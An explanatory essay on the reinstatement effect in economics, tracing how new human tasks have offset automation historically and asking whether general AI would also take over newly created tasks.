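# The reinstatement effect: can new human tasks offset automation by general AI?

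## How do automation and new tasks change the demand for human work?

The reinstatement effect is the rise in the share of tasks that people do when technology creates new tasks for them. Its counterpart is the displacement effect, the fall in that share when machines take over tasks. In the models of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, reinstatement has kept displacement from steadily shrinking workers' share of income.

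Both automation and new tasks changed the work of the mathematician Dorothy Vaughan. In December 1943 the Langley Memorial Aeronautical Laboratory in Hampton, Virginia, hired her as a "computer", then a job title. Her unit, according to NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan*, used slide rules, mechanical calculators and film readings to turn wind-tunnel and flight measurements into figures that engineers could work with. Electronic computers later took over such arithmetic. After 1958 Vaughan worked in the laboratory's new computing division and became an expert programmer in FORTRAN, which did not exist when Langley hired her.

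Displaced workers do not always move into the new jobs themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to young women in US cities when mechanical switching replaced telephone operators, comparing cities that made the change at different times. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but later cohorts of young women found work as often as before because clerical and service jobs grew, including some in new categories of work. However, women who were operators when the machines arrived were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work ten years later.

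Employment, earnings and how displaced workers fare during the transition are separate outcomes, and one can stay steady while another gets worse. Economists add a fourth, the labor share, which is the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Most of the theory below is about the labor share, and it is easy to mistake its results for conclusions about the other three outcomes.

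### Tasks, old and new

A task is a unit of work needed to produce something, which a person or a machine may perform. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that tasks can be defined broadly or narrowly. Either way, a job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over some of them before they take over all of them. Automation is technology that lets capital (machines, software, AI) do a task that only people could do before. For example, AI systems now handle customer service inquiries that human agents used to handle (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025).

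A new task is one that did not exist before. In the Acemoglu–Restrepo models, it is also one in which people have the advantage over machines, a qualification that becomes important later. Data science is an example. US statistical agencies first recognized the occupation in 2018, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that by 2024 it employed 246,000 people at median earnings of $113,000. Over roughly the same period, AI translation tools became good and common, and US employment of professional translators fell slightly.

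A new job title is weak evidence of a new task in this sense. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery. "Amazon warehouse picker" is arguably a new occupation, but many people already had the skills it requires or could learn them quickly, so the pay was low. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this closer to "more work" than to "new work".

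People's advantage in new tasks is a comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they are better at it, relative to other tasks, than a rival is, even if the rival is better at every task. Suppose a machine does sums a thousand times faster than a clerk and drafts letters twice as fast. The machine is better at both, but the clerk has a comparative advantage in letters. As long as machine time is scarce, more work gets done if the machine does the sums and the clerk drafts the letters.

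### The 2019 model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, place the tasks in production on a scale from N − 1 to N. Capital can do every task up to a point I, and people do the tasks from I to N. People are more productive relative to capital in tasks higher on the scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that prices make it worthwhile for firms to use capital wherever they can, and to take up new tasks with labor as soon as these appear.

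Technology can shift the boundary between people and machines in two ways. Automation raises I, so capital takes over the lowest tasks that people were still doing. New tasks raise N. Because the range keeps its length, each new task at the top displaces an old one at the bottom that capital was doing. One can think of this as a new version of a task replacing an obsolete one.

The labor share, s, follows from the division of tasks and from what the two factors cost:

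s = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ)]

Γ is the share of tasks that people do, weighted by how productive people and capital are in their respective tasks. w and r are the costs of labor and capital, adjusted for their general productivity, so w stays the same when a wage rise is fully matched by higher productivity from better tools. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks mostly complement each other. For example, doubling the number of scans a hospital does would not make up for halving its number of surgeons.

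When σ equals 1, the exponent on the cost term is zero and the term drops out. The weights inside Γ drop out too, and what remains is very simple:

s = N − I

The labor share is just the length of the stretch of tasks that people do. Here is a worked example.

| | Tasks in use | Capital does | People do | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: N = 1, I = 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 |
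| Automation: I rises to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| New tasks: N rises to 1.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.6 |

The drop from 0.6 to 0.5 is the displacement effect, and the rise back to 0.6 is the reinstatement effect. The tasks between 0.4 and 0.5 stay automated, and people get different tasks at the other end of the scale. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the people who lost the old tasks are the ones who get the new ones.

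Most everyday technical progress changes neither N nor I. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) distinguish technologies that automate or create tasks from those that make labor or capital better at what it already does. They use electricians as an example. An electric cable stripper makes the electrician faster at an old task, and a lighter, quicker stripper improves the machine. Neither changes which tasks people and machines do, so the labor share hardly moves. A robot that installs cable by itself raises I. Ethernet, fiber optics and occupancy sensors raised N by creating installation work that nobody had needed before.

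Cheaper capital leaves the labor share exactly unchanged only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. If σ is 0.5 and people do 60 percent of the weighted tasks, halving capital's cost relative to labor's raises the labor share from 0.60 to about 0.68. The share rises because machines have become cheaper only at tasks they already did. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, making some of them cheaper shifts the share of total spending toward the more expensive human tasks.

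### Why so-so automation hurts most

Automation can raise workers' total income even as it reduces their share of income. It cuts costs, which increases output and raises demand for labor in all the tasks that people still do. This productivity effect works against displacement.

Labor's total pay is its share of output multiplied by output. In the example, output starts at 100 and labor earns 60. After automation raises I to 0.5, labor earns half of output. If output rises to 130, labor earns 65, which is more than before despite its smaller share. If output rises only to 102, labor earns 51. With a fixed number of workers, average pay then falls by 15 percent. If wages cannot fall, employment falls instead.

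Workers as a group break even only if output reaches 120, so a technology that takes over a tenth of all tasks has to raise output by a fifth, which is a large increase. When σ is 1 and the amounts of labor and capital are fixed, the gain in output depends only on how many tasks move from labor to capital and how much cheaper capital is at each one. For automating a tenth of tasks to raise output by 20 percent, machines must do those tasks for about a sixth of what labor costs.

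Firms will automate even when the savings are small. A self-checkout till that costs a shop 2 percent less than a cashier is worth installing, and it displaces the cashier just as fully as one that costs 80 percent less. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they are good enough for firms to adopt but too weak to produce much of a productivity effect. On their account, these technologies threaten wages more than highly productive ones do.

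Unlike automation, new tasks raise both output and the labor share, because firms adopt a new task only if people do it more cheaply than capital did the old task it replaces. If new tasks raise N to 1.1 and output from 102 to 105, labor earns 63, more than it did at the start. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore write that automation "may reduce labor demand" while new tasks always raise it.

The calculation treats all labor as the same, but workers have particular skills that can lose their value. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that makes aircraft maintenance so easy that anyone handy with a screwdriver can do it. Airlines might well hire more technicians as a result, but they would have no reason to keep paying for certified expertise, so mechanics' wages would fall even as employment in the trade grew.

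### The race between automation and new tasks

So far, changes in N and I have come from outside the model. In the 2019 model, new tasks need not arrive when automation does, so a stable labor share would be luck. Luck is a poor explanation for a labor share that was broadly stable through two centuries of growth and repeated waves of automation, though how well new tasks have kept up in recent decades is an empirical matter. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) offers a better explanation, in which research for profit produces both automation and new tasks.

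In this model, a fixed supply of scientists can work on either automating existing tasks or creating new ones, and they choose whichever pays more. An invention that automates a task earns money by replacing labor with cheaper capital, so it is worth more when labor is more expensive relative to capital at point I. An invention that creates a task earns money because labor doing the newest task replaces capital doing the oldest, so it is worth more when labor is cheaper at point N.

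As an illustration, suppose capital costs 1.00 per unit of any task. People cost 1.50 per unit in the next task to be automated, where they are relatively unproductive, and 0.80 in the newest task, where they are most productive. Automating one more task then saves 0.50 per unit, while creating a new one saves 0.20.

1. Capital takes over a stretch of tasks, and the same number of workers compete for the tasks that remain.
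2. Wages fall relative to the cost of capital. Say they fall by a tenth.
3. People now cost 1.35 at the edge of automation, so automating the next task saves only 0.35.
4. People cost 0.72 in the newest task, so creating one saves 0.28.
5. Some scientists leave automation for new tasks. N begins to catch up with I, demand for labor recovers, and so do wages.

In the reverse case, a burst of new tasks makes labor expensive, which draws scientists back into automation. Because this mechanism works through the price of labor, automation slows only after workers become cheaper relative to capital. Inventors also consider more than one year's savings, since the return on a new task lasts only until the task is automated. This complicates the mathematics but doesn't change the direction of the effect.

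When the forces are in balance, N and I advance at the same speed, so the distance between them stays constant. Economists call this a balanced growth path. If the distance is 0.6 and both N and I rise by 0.02 a year, people do each new task for 30 years, capital does it for another 20, and then it drops out of use. Automation continues on this path without reducing the labor share.

Stable growth of this kind has conditions. Write W for the wage, R for the cost of renting a unit of capital, and γ(z) for how much one worker produces in task z, with the productivity of capital set to 1. Then the balanced path needs

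W / γ(N) < R < W / γ(I)

People must be cheaper than capital in the newest task, or nobody gains by creating work for them, and capital must be cheaper than people at the edge of automation, or nobody gains by automating. Scientists must also expect the same return from research on automation as from research on new tasks. Otherwise they would all move into the better-paid kind, and the gap between the edge of automation and the newest task would widen or narrow.

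The other long-run outcome is full automation. If the long-run rental rate of capital, R, is low enough relative to the wage, machines are cheaper than people even in the newest task. Research into new tasks then becomes unprofitable, I catches up with N, capital does all the work, and the labor share falls to zero. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how patient savers are, because the return they demand sets the minimum for R. Patient savers accumulate capital until it is very cheap. Full automation was therefore part of the theory from the beginning, and Acemoglu and Restrepo treat it as a real possibility in theory, though they give most of their attention to the balanced path.

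Even on the balanced path, the economy returns to its old labor share only if the burst of automation was a run of chance discoveries. If automation has become permanently easier to invent, the economy settles on a new path with a lower labor share and perhaps lower employment. The market's balance may also be a poor one, because firms decide whether to automate based on the wage they pay. Where that wage is higher than what the worker could produce elsewhere, a machine can save the firm money while saving the economy little or nothing. This tilts firms toward too much automation, a good deal of it presumably so-so.

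A stable overall labor share also doesn't protect every worker. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model with workers of different skill levels, automation takes tasks from less skilled workers and new tasks go first to more skilled ones, so a surge of either raises inequality. Inequality levels off only once the new tasks are standardized enough for less skilled workers to do them. Schools that are slow to teach the skills new tasks require could also delay the recovery.

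### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief expected human labor to become "less and less important". He compared workers to horses, which had been indispensable until early twentieth-century machines made them redundant. He did not see how new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Tractors and trucks took over horses' tasks, and horses could not move to more complex ones. But when machines took over textile work, metalworking and parts of mining in the British Industrial Revolution, people moved into engineering, repair, clerical work, management and finance.

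This is a fair answer to Leontief about the past. In the models, however, people's advantage in new tasks is an assumption. It comes from letting human productivity relative to capital rise along the scale, and the whole reinstatement effect depends on it. In the worked example, new tasks between 1 and 1.1 brought the labor share back to 0.6 because people did them. If capital had been able to do them from the first day, people would have kept the tasks from 0.5 to 1, and the labor share would have stayed at 0.5.

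## Have new tasks offset automation so far?

In the 2019 paper that contains the model above, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks made up for nearly all the work that automation took from people in the United States between 1947 and 1987, and about half of it between 1987 and 2017. There is no count of all the tasks in an economy, so they inferred the balance from industries' labor shares. The economist David Autor and his coauthors have since counted new kinds of job more directly. They find that new work raises demand for labor, but that much of that work now goes to people with degrees.

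### Inferring tasks from labor shares

Acemoglu and Restrepo break down growth in the wage bill per person, which is the total that private employers pay their workers divided by the population. It rises when output per person rises or when production shifts toward industries that pay more of their income to labor. Within an industry, labor's share also changes when wages change relative to the cost of capital. They estimate these three effects and attribute the rest of the growth to changes in which tasks people do.

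Suppose labor's share of an industry's income falls from 60 to 57 percent, a drop of 5 percent. Over the same years, labor becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to capital, after adjusting for general productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates use an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, at which the price change alone would have raised the labor share by about 0.8 percent. After removing this price effect, the remaining change is a fall of 5.8 percent. They average these remaining changes over five years, count the negative ones as displacement and the positive ones as reinstatement, and add up the results across 43 industries for the earlier period and 61 for the later one.

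| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Shifts between industries and changes in factor prices account for the small remainder. Displacement in manufacturing after 1987 ran at about 1.1 percent a year, or roughly 30 percent over the period. Across the private economy, the worse balance between displacement and new tasks reduced labor demand by about 10 percent over thirty years.

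That loss is substantial but explains only part of the slowdown. Annual growth in the wage bill fell by about 1.2 percentage points, of which weaker productivity growth accounts for about 0.9 and the balance of tasks for about 0.3. The two may have a common cause, since new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation adds little to it. The wage bill combines employment and pay, so these figures do not distinguish between lost jobs and lost raises.

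### How far to trust the residual

Anything else that changes an industry's labor share ends up in the same residual. If firms gain the power to raise prices further above their costs, profits rise, labor's share falls, and the method records automation where there was none. The same happens if employers with few competitors start paying workers less than they produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge both problems and leave them to later work. Offshoring also looks like displacement, because moving a task to another country removes it from domestic labor's share, just as automating it does.

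Separating displacement from reinstatement also requires assuming that an industry undergoes only one of them at a time. If automation cuts an industry's labor share by 3 percent while new tasks raise it by 2 percent, the method records displacement of 1 percent and no reinstatement. It therefore underestimates both effects, though the net change is right. So the evidence that the balance turned against labor after 1987 is stronger than the evidence that reinstatement slowed.

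To check what the residual captures, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared it with outside data. Industries with more robots, more routine jobs or more automated machinery had larger shifts against labor. Shifts were more favorable to labor in industries with more workers in occupations that had many new job titles, according to the 1991 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalog of jobs. The same was true of industries with more workers in occupations that had many tasks workers described as emerging. These patterns held after allowing for Chinese imports and offshoring.

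Rising market power alone would not obviously produce this pattern. General improvements in labor or capital could explain the changes in labor shares without any change in tasks only if they were several times larger than all the productivity growth of the past seven decades. But the checks cover only 1987 to 2017, so the residual is the only evidence for the near-perfect balance of the earlier decades.

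### When machines came to the farm

In the nineteenth century, machines displaced labor in American farming while demand for labor grew in another industry. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced hand labor, and labor's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Farming was then about a third of the economy, but Acemoglu and Restrepo report that total demand for labor still rose.

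Part of the reason was that production and employment moved from farming, where labor received 17 percent of income around 1870, to industry, where it received about 50 percent. Labor's share within industry also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo take as a sign of new tasks in factories and, later, offices. This too is an inference from labor shares, though historians' accounts of growing factory and clerical employment support it.

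Since 1987, the shift between industries has not given labor comparable help. Services pay about the same share of their income to labor as manufacturing does, so moving production from factories to services hardly changes labor's overall share. Any offset to automation has therefore had to come almost entirely from new tasks.

### Counting new jobs

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new work in an index of about 30,000 job titles that the US Census Bureau keeps for its coders. Americans describe their jobs on census forms in their own words. When coders keep finding a description that fits no existing title, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones. For example, they did not count "software applications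 developer" as new because "software developer" was already there.

Airplane designers entered the index in 1950, mental-health counselors in 1970, artificial intelligence specialists in 2000 and cybersecurity analysts in 2018. These dates show when a job became common enough to list, which can be long after someone first did it. Sommeliers, for example, entered only in 2010. The bureau does not systematically remove old titles, so the index does not show when old work disappears.

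Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles were new since 1940. The figure is rough because the census does not publish how many people hold each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they assumed that 5 percent of its workers had new jobs.

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four economists, tests that assumption using what individual workers wrote about their jobs in a large Census Bureau survey. It finds that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method would have put the share at about a third. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too high as well, though job titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had more time to gain workers.

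The direct count also allows a rough comparison of pace. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers had jobs introduced in the previous two decades, which is about the same rate per decade as 18.3 percent over five decades. Autor and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because employment in a new job title may not grow evenly over time. Still, the comparison shows no sign of the slowdown in reinstatement that the labor shares suggest. The two measures can differ because the direct count does not measure what new jobs pay.

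### New work moved to the ends of the pay scale

From 1940 to 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Autor and colleagues find that the amount of new work in those factory and clerical occupations dropped sharply after 1980. New professional jobs made up for the drop among people with a college education, while most of the new work that replaced it for everyone else was in low-paid personal and health services.

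Acemoglu is quoted in the robotics publication Robohub as saying that many of the new opportunities from the 1960s to the 1980s benefited low-skill workers, while more recent ones have arrived more slowly and favored the highly skilled. New work can keep people employed but pay many of them less than the middle-income jobs of the past would have.

### Does innovation create the new work?

An occupation may gain new titles simply because it is growing. To find out whether technology is responsible, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued since 1920 with each occupation's job titles, which describe what it provides, and with descriptions of the tasks its workers perform. They counted patents that resembled the titles as augmenting the occupation and patents that resembled the tasks as automating it. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmenting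 the work of nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counted as automating the work of mail handlers.

The two kinds of innovation often reach the same occupations. Between 1980 and 2018 the correlation between them was 0.74, where 1 would mean they always rose together. A growing market could attract both kinds of patent as well as new job titles, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

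Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. A breakthrough patent differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Inventors cannot easily foresee when a breakthrough will come, yet it tends to lead to more patents in its field about twenty years later. Occupations related to an earlier breakthrough therefore saw more innovation for reasons that had little to do with current demand for their work.

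With this method, 10 percent more augmenting patents led to about 2 percent more new titles in an occupation over a decade. Automating patents had no clear effect on new titles. Over a decade, employment grew 0.36 percent more with 10 percent more augmenting patents and 0.42 percent less with 10 percent more automating patents. Some occupations have many times more relevant patents than others, so these small effects can add up to large differences.

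This is good evidence that the two forces in the theory exist and pull in opposite directions. It does not establish which is larger overall, because the employment estimates compare occupations within the same industry. They show some occupations growing relative to others, which could happen whether total demand for labor rose or fell.

The estimated effect of augmenting patents on employment was about half as large after 1980 as before, while the estimated effect of automating patents nearly doubled. The margins of error are so wide that these changes could be due to chance. Simpler correlations, which are more precise but less able to separate cause from effect, show a clearer shift in the same direction. A real shift seems likely because Acemoglu and Restrepo's labor-share data show a matching change, but its size is uncertain.

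The amount of new work can depend on trade, demographics and public investment as well as technology. Occupations that faced more Chinese import competition gained fewer new titles, while those that served the needs of a changing population, such as practical nurses, gained more. Autor and colleagues also looked at counties where the US government financed large factories during the Second World War. In 1940 the share of workers in new jobs was no different there than in comparable counties, but by 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher, a noticeable difference when the national share was about 7 percent.

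### Who gets new work, and what it pays

People under 30 and people with more education are more likely to do new work, even within the same detailed occupation. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to do new work in 2011–2023, with occupation, industry and county held constant. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that new tasks go first to more skilled workers.

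People in new work earn about 17 percent more than others on average, mostly because new jobs are more common in well-paid occupations. Autor and colleagues find a premium of 1.8 percent among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is almost 4 percent for jobs linked to new technology and about 1 percent for other new jobs. Even these smaller figures may partly reflect more capable people choosing new work.

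Autor and colleagues attribute the premium to scarcity. Few people have the expertise that a new job requires, so employers pay more for it until others learn it. From 2011 to 2023, jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid nearly 5 percent more than comparable jobs that existed by 1970. Those introduced between 1980 and 2000 paid 1.6 percent more, and those from the 1970s paid slightly less.

The pay premium for new work seems to fade over a few decades. The data do not follow the same jobs as they age, so the newest jobs could instead be better paid for some lasting reason. But the premium is smaller for older jobs, both among those linked to technology and among others, which makes fading more likely. If it does fade, workers as a group need a continuing supply of new work to keep earning it.

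Some of the benefit to individuals lasts. Autor and colleagues linked census records from 1940 and 1950 and found that people who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar people, after accounting for whether they were still doing new work.

### The record since 2022

The census index cannot yet show what new work has appeared since generative AI came into wide use. It was last updated for 2018, so even the survey answers from 2023 show only who held jobs already on that list. Autor and colleagues suggest searching workers' own job descriptions for new specialties instead of waiting for the bureau to add titles. Researchers have also used job postings to study new work, but generative AI makes postings easier to write, and employers may post more jobs that they have little intention of filling.

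Employment data are much more current. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It rose by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks language models are most able to do or speed up.

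Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people but did not let more of them go, and base pay changed little.

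Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks by about half when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, and it is also smaller in national surveys. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, and other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain, according to the Stanford policy institute SIEPR.

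The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with its help. The declines for young workers were concentrated in the occupations where people mostly delegate, while employment in the others was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

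Payroll records measure net employment, so we can't treat those two groups as displacement and reinstatement. If an occupation loses 100 jobs to automation and gains 80 from new tasks, the records show a loss of 20. If employment rises, the cause may be new tasks, or AI may have made the old work cheaper, so customers want more of it. We therefore can't tell from payroll data whether new human tasks are keeping up with AI.

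The decline in hiring could still affect new work, because young, educated people have usually been the first to take it up. If firms stop hiring them for routine entry-level tasks, fewer may gain the experience that new specialties require. The existing data are too recent to test this.

The longer record shows that economies can create a great deal of new human work while machines take over old work, but the gains need not equal the losses. Nearly all of that record, however, comes from a time when machines could do only some kinds of task. For example, one patent that Autor and colleagues examined covers a method of storing confidential information. It automated work for billing clerks and augmented the work of computer scientists, who could use it to build such systems. It had both effects because the software could do the clerks' tasks but not the computer scientists'.

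## Would general AI take the new tasks too?

In the Acemoglu–Restrepo models, new tasks raise the labor share only if people do them. In the worked example, the labor share stays at 0.5 if machines do the new tasks from the start, because people still do only the tasks from 0.5 to 1.

The outcome is worse for people if new tasks keep arriving and machines do all of them. Each new task replaces an old one at the bottom of the scale. At first, the replaced tasks are ones that machines did. Once N passes 1.5, they are ones that people did, and when N reaches 2, people have no tasks left. In this case, new tasks would displace people even if machines never took over a task that people already did.

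Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define general AI as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. By that definition, it could do the new tasks too. The remaining dispute is over whether people would keep some tasks anyway, and how long they would keep the rest.

### How long a new task stays human

AI can shrink the labor share without doing new tasks from the first day. If N and I both rise by D each year, a task stays human for

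(N − I) / D years

In the earlier example, D was 0.02 and each new task was automated after 30 years. Suppose AI cuts that delay to 5 years while new tasks keep arriving at the old pace. People then do only the tasks that appeared in the past five years, and their share settles at 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. New tasks would have to arrive six times as fast to bring that share back to 0.6.

| Years a task stays human | New tasks a year (D) | Labor share |
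|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

This is arithmetic from the model with σ equal to 1, not a forecast. But the last row is demanding because it requires everything people do for a living to be less than five years old. By comparison, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the share of US labor in job titles less than a decade old at 3.8 percent in 1990 and 11.4 percent in 2000. Tasks can change while a job title stays the same, so the true turnover was probably faster, though surely nowhere near 100 percent in five years.

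The self-correcting force in the 2018 model would also be weaker if general AI soon took over new tasks. Cheaper labor makes new human tasks more profitable to invent, but the inventor profits only while people do them. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a profit of $1 a year is worth about $15 today if it lasts 30 years, but only about $4 if it lasts 5.

Cost could slow the adoption of AI even for tasks it can already do. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, that estimate was for systems that firms had to adapt to particular tasks. A general model can spread its development cost over many tasks, so the delay may be much shorter.

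### Are new jobs made of old functions?

Korinek and Suh argue that the jobs innovation creates are only new combinations of existing "atomistic" tasks, which are basic mental operations much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their faces.

Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what output is wanted, drafts a prompt, reads and judges the result, and decides whether to try again. People did all these things long before generative AI existed. An AI that had mastered them could do prompt engineering as soon as someone thought of it.

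Earlier machines could not do such a wide range of work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out that electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could not do the work those people moved on to. Dorothy Vaughan, for example, could move from calculating to programming because the machine that took over her arithmetic could not write its own FORTRAN programs. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to do new jobs as they arose, unless it had been tailored only to the existing ones.

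This argument is weakest where it moves from functions to whole jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step job without error only 36 percent of the time. People might therefore keep doing new combinations of functions for a while, even if AI can perform each one. But Korinek and Suh count planning and keeping track of the plan among the basic functions. If AI becomes reliable at those too, people's advantage in combining steps will be temporary.

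Autor and colleagues attribute the pay premium for new work to scarce expertise. That scarcity is another reason to expect human work to continue. AI may also lack the expertise at first, since there are few examples of the work to learn from. But once one AI system acquires it, the developer can run as many copies as the available computing power allows. Each person has to learn it separately, which is presumably why the premium takes decades to fade. The evidence for the premium comes from a period when workers with new expertise competed mainly with other people.

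The complexity of tasks might also have no upper limit, so that automation never finishes. Korinek and Suh model this case, measuring complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Even then, human work holds its value only if the hardest tasks make up a large enough part of the economy and people can do them. Korinek and Suh consider a limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity. That seems right in principle, though it leaves open how far away the limit is.

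### How fast AI is taking on varied work

The *Remote Labor Index* tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 of them in fields such as architecture, game development and video production, mostly from professionals on the platform Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

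In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. More than a third of the AI submissions were incomplete, and about a sixth had corrupted files. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3 percent for the model of that name, and 17.9 to 21.3 percent for the other models with scores in its benchmark table.

Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, so developers cannot train models on their answers. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can handle varied projects it has not seen before. But people already knew how to do these kinds of work.

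AI research is closer to new work because many of its tasks involve systems that did not exist a year earlier. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depends on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

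Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. In interviews, the researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better at coming up with ideas.

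The same laboratories also have new work for people, such as setting goals for agents and checking what they produce. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and its consequences, and revised fourteen others. Someone has to catch such errors, but in mathematics a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, and OpenAI released many of its proofs in that form. People are more likely to keep the checking where it depends on judgment, at least while AI's judgment remains poor.

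The *Remote Labor Index* excludes physical work, projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear. Its success rate does not account for the cost of running the AI. OpenAI's figures cover only tasks that its researchers chose to delegate.

More importantly, neither shows how long AI takes to master a task after it first appears, which the worked example depends on. Still, AI's success rate on varied freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, so people seem very unlikely to keep new tasks of that kind for 30 years. These results offer much less guidance about physical work and work that depends on personal contact.

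### Simulations that assume the answer

Researchers who simulate the effects of AI on jobs have to assume a rate at which new human tasks appear, because they have no measurement to use. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) assumes that new roles will replace 50 to 80 percent of the jobs that AI agents displace. In its lowest scenario, it multiplies about 58,000 lost jobs by these percentages to get 29,000 to 46,000 new ones. The paper fairly describes the range as consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings, but their figures concern demand for labor in a period when machines were far less general.

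*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models an economy in which automation lowers the labor share and new tasks raise it. In the model, lower wages also reduce spending, which reduces profits and leads firms to automate more. The labor share holds steady, falls to a lower level or collapses, depending on how fast new tasks appear and how fast AI improves.

Chen assumes that more capable AI creates more new human tasks, with diminishing returns. He reasons that training, regulation and the reorganization of firms take time, and that generative AI automates the cognitive work in which new tasks used to be most common. These reasons are sensible, but the simulation cannot test the assumption. Chen also caps the share of tasks that AI can ever do at between 40 and 80 percent, which rules out general AI.

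In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), the labor share settles near 40 percent with no reinstatement and near 60 percent when new tasks balance automation. The simulation shows how much the labor share depends on reinstatement, but it provides no evidence about which case is more likely.

### When customers want a person

People could keep some work even if AI does it equally well, because customers, laws or traditions require a person. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Acemoglu's coauthor Pascual Restrepo doubts that this is a firm barrier to automation. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. A patient with that option might not insist on a human.

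Restrepo expects people may keep some work that the economy can grow without, possibly including crafts, hospitality and judging. The computing power needed to replace a therapist, for example, might be so great that it would be better used elsewhere. People would then still have jobs, but labor's share of income would still fall toward zero in his model.

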